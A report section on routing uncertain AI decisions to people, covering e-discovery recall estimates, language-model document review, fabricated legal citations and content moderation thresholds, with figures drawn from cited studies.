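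### The cutoff and the elusion test

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes the usual method, *continuous active learning*. Reviewers read the highest-scoring documents first and label each one, and the model, a conventional classifier, learns from the labels and rescores the rest. Reviewers stop when the queue yields few responsive documents. Stopping in effect accepts the model's classification of every unread document as "not responsive".

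To estimate what the cutoff missed, reviewers read a random sample of the unread pile, which is called an *elusion test*. ACEDS gives an invented example with 5,000,000 documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 responsive and 750,000 not responsive, and nobody read the other 4,000,000. In a sample of 2,000 unread documents, 40 turn out to be responsive. That is 2%, or about 80,000 documents in the whole pile. *Recall*, the share of all responsive documents that the process found, is then

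250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

This gate's selective risk is only 2%, but responsive documents are so rare that this 2% includes a quarter of them. That rate is estimated from 40 responsive documents in a sample of 2,000, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 1.5% and 2.7%, which puts recall between 70% and 81%.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the reviewers made no mistakes. Suppose someone also checks samples of the documents they did read.

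| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

There are now 605,000 responsive documents. The process correctly identified 225,000 of them, a recall of 37%. The elusion test checks only the cases the model decided, so it can't detect errors in the cases that went to people.

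The article's author works for an e-discovery company and advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests. But the same problem occurs in real reviews. The article cites a 2024 comparison in which an elusion-based method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. Federal courts in the Uber and insulin-pricing lawsuits have rejected plans that relied on an elusion sample alone and required samples from all three piles.

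### Language models as document reviewers

A conventional classifier must be trained on labeled documents, whereas a language model can follow the instructions a legal team already writes for its reviewers. *Beyond the Bar*, written partly by staff of the software company Relativity, first tried this with GPT-4 in a live legal matter.

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison by Keeling and colleagues of two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. Relativity's language-model tool, aiR, labeled every document in one review, and a team of contract lawyers worked with active learning in the other. A subject-matter expert then labeled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. The hours come from Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, and the rates from Cormack and Grossman's *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*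 (2026).

| | Language model | Active learning and contract lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Human work | 18 hours, one lawyer | 1,123 hours, 24 people |

Precision is the share of selected documents that are responsive. These rates imply that the language model selected 224 documents in the sample to find 64 responsive ones, while the team selected 120 and found 47. The team had reported 100% recall from its own elusion test, because contract lawyers had read and wrongly rejected the responsive documents it missed.

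Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed the data and consider the comparison unfair because the team's result counts only documents that a contract lawyer approved, whereas nobody filtered the language model's selections. If the contract lawyers make the final decision in both reviews, recall is 64% for active learning and 59.5% for the language model. If the software's selections are left unfiltered in both, recall is 97.2% and 88%. A cheaper form of active learning, trained on only 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, roughly matched the language model. Cormack and Grossman developed that method, so they have a stake too. The language model did save hours, but the saving seems to come mostly from dropping the contract lawyers, which an older model would also have allowed.

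The language model's scores were too coarse to work well for deciding which documents to send to humans. The tool sorts documents into a few grades, such as "marginal" and "highly responsive", and Cormack and Grossman found only two usable cutoffs and no principled way to choose between them. The grades do carry some information, since the tool agreed with the expert noticeably more at the stricter cutoff, which means it was more often wrong about documents in the lower grades. But a legal team that needed 80% recall could not set the tool to reach it, whereas an active-learning model ranks the documents and lets the team stop at any point in the ranking.

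Courts are starting to hear disputes over these tools. Whittaker's *AI-Assisted Disclosure* discusses *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a 2026 California case about LinkedIn's use of aiR.

### When the experts disagree

All of these figures depend on treating one expert's labels as correct. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those the contract lawyers had selected. Such disagreement is normal. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both reviewers call responsive by the number that at least one of them does. In earlier studies, agreement between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. Even when one expert judged the same documents twice, agreement was only 0.60 to 0.81.

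Cameron reports that researchers showed the Redgrave expert the language model's reasoning for 151 close calls marked "not responsive". The expert then changed ten to "responsive" and six to "borderline". Either the first labels had missed about 12% of the responsive documents, or the expert made some unwarranted changes because the model's reasoning was fluent. The study doesn't show which, because no second expert checked the changes, and nobody tested whether the expert would also drop a "responsive" label after reading the model's reasoning against it.

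When reviewers disagree this much, a threshold that is acceptable when judged by the contract lawyers' labels could fail badly when judged by the expert's, though both may have interpreted the same instructions reasonably.

### Legal research without a usable score

Legal research tools write answers in prose and cite cases or statutes to support them. Published tests of these tools report no confidence score that a lawyer could compare with a threshold. Courts expect lawyers to read every authority they cite, whatever its source, so in effect every answer needs review.

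In the best-known test of AI legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, although some vendors had advertised citations free of such errors. In the 2024 preprint, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Both products have changed since then, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

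Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested four newer products in July 2025 on 200 questions that law firms helped write. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who produced them. Accuracy was 80% for ChatGPT and 78–81% for the three specialized tools. On an overall score that also covered source quality, the products got 74–78% and practicing lawyers without AI got 69%. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appears in the results, so the test doesn't show whether their tools have improved.

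The products occasionally reported that they could not find the right documents, which is a crude way of abstaining. ChatGPT and Midpage each did this on eight of the 200 questions, and Alexi on two. With accuracy around 80%, notices on at most 4% of the questions could flag only a small part of the faulty answers. A fixed rule might work better. For example, a firm could first send a lawyer every question that involves the law of more than one jurisdiction, since scores on the 14 such questions were 14 points lower on average.

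### The count of invented citations

In 2023, a federal judge in *Mata v. Avianca* sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

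The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, but delays in adding cases probably explain part of the decline. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 earlier cases, about 230 more than the database seems to have held at the end of 2025. If older cases keep being added at that rate, the counts for the latest quarters are still incomplete. An error rate also can't be calculated from the database, because it includes only mistakes that a court noticed and nobody knows how many filings used AI.

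A controlled test gives less reason for optimism about the models themselves. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name didn't match the reference. The share of false citations was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lowest rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. The test included no 2026 models, so it can't confirm or refute Charlotin's explanation.

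### Why a fluent false citation passes a confidence gate

Even if a firm had a confidence score and held back low-scoring briefs, it could miss a fabricated citation if the score were an average over the whole text. Legal citations follow a rigid format, so most of their tokens are easy to predict whether or not the case exists. Only the names and a few numbers identify the case, and the average hides low confidence in them, as it did for the drug name in the earlier example of a 20-token answer. Liu and colleagues' study includes a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

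The score may also answer the wrong question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and stage of the case. A model can be confident that a case exists, and right about it, while misstating what the court held. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. The tool might answer sensibly and cite a case, but the case would turn out not to say that. Such errors are common in court too. Of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026, 933 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support, according to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*

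Looking up a citation in a database is a better way to check that the case exists than any confidence score, and a citation that matches nothing can be blocked. Checking whether the case supports the claim is harder. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 search legal databases for them. It caught 84.4% of the errors, including nearly all altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer would have to read the flagged cases to tell which warnings were correct, and a person without a lawyer may not have a subscription to the databases that hold those cases.

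### Tests in which the right authority is missing

Demir tested whether models decline when no listed answer is right. Each item in the test, taken from CaseHOLD, gives a passage from a US court opinion, and the model has to pick the holding that the court attributed to a cited case. Demir added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 items and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six ordinary language models, mostly small and cheap, picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 items.

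Demir also tested four *decision models*, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items, but also declined in 26% of the items that contained the right holding. The models' probability for "none of these" separated the two kinds of item with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89, so a firm could set a threshold on it.

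Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of all items. Accepting its answer only when a decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same holding reduced that to 9.4%. The share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The error rates look low partly because they are percentages of all items, including those where no holding was accepted. Among the holdings accepted when both models agreed, between 14% and 17% must have been wrong, compared with about 24% for Gemini alone, so a lawyer would still have to read them before filing.

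Stricter settings did better. If a wrong citation counts as ten times worse than a needless review, the best combination for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. The ratio of ten is illustrative because nobody has measured the real one, and it may be too low for a lawyer who risks sanctions.

Many firms can't send client documents to an outside service, so Demir also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to run on a firm's own computer. One version learned from Jev's probabilities and another from the right answers. Their calibration was almost identical, with expected calibration errors of 0.025 and 0.023. But the version that learned from the right answers was much better at detecting whether the right holding was present, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.777.

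CaseHOLD treats what the citing court wrote as the right answer. Lawyers therefore don't have to agree on an answer, but the court may have misread the earlier case. Other tests also use fixed answers. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) applied selective prediction to the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases, and *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) examines conformal methods for predicting judgments. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) includes questions such as whether a contract falls under the common law or the commercial code. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), researchers asked models whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a statement. According to Demir, they found Jev cheaper and faster than nine language models but less accurate than the hosted ones.

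All of this evidence comes from laboratory work. No study discussed here measures how routing research answers by confidence at a law firm affects clients, the hours worked or the number of errors that reach a court. The evidence for document review is better because people can read a random sample of the documents, but the Redgrave comparison covers only a single matter.

### Content moderation

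Online platforms have to check far more posts for rule violations than people could review unaided. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe a complete design for sending doubtful cases to human moderators. Several of them work for Zefr, a company in Los Angeles. They tested the design on existing collections of labeled posts and videos, not on a live platform.

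The language model outputs a single digit for one of four answers: the post breaks the rule, it doesn't, the evidence is inconclusive, or the rule is unclear. A second, much simpler model then estimates the chance that the answer is right from the token probabilities, the stated confidence and whether the answer was one of the last two. If the estimate is below a threshold, a person decides. A senior moderator can judge inconclusive evidence, such as a blurry video, but an unclear rule needs rewriting.

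For GPT-4o-mini on English text, the reported scores imply the following results in a test of 900 decisions that included 150 errors. The first column uses only the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers.

| | Probability gap | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 117 | 105 |
| Right answers sent needlessly | 214 | 43 |
| Coverage | 63% | 84% |
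| Selective risk | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The combined estimate reached nearly the same error rate with fewer than half the reviews. The improvement was smaller for most other models, and on videos in 12 languages some models gained nothing. Asking the model to reason step by step first made it more confident and worse calibrated.

The reported savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. By Chow's rule, a review is then worthwhile only if the model's answer has less than about a 36% chance of being right. The 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors and caught about 105, a saving of roughly 7% compared with trusting every answer. Bachar and colleagues report a drop from $127 to $38, but their formula subtracts the cost of caught errors from a total that already excludes those errors.

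That cost of an error is an estimate of the business lost when customers leave. It excludes the harm to someone who sees a violent threat or whose lawful post is removed. A public body that counted those harms would set a higher threshold and need more moderators.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models with four built for moderation. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Deferring low-confidence cases lowered selective risk for every model. However, one model flagged 85% of harmless content, while another missed 54% of harmful content. Two systems with the same selective risk could therefore harm different groups, with one mostly affecting people whose harmless content is flagged and the other mostly affecting people exposed to harmful content.

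Moderators often disagree about satire, coded language and reclaimed slurs, the posts where human judgment matters most. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be most confident about the posts that divide people. A system that sends only low-confidence posts to moderators would then decide the contested posts automatically and send moderators the ones they agree on. The study recommends testing any routing score against records of how human raters disagreed. Its own records come from the raters of one collection of online comments, and another community might disagree about different posts.
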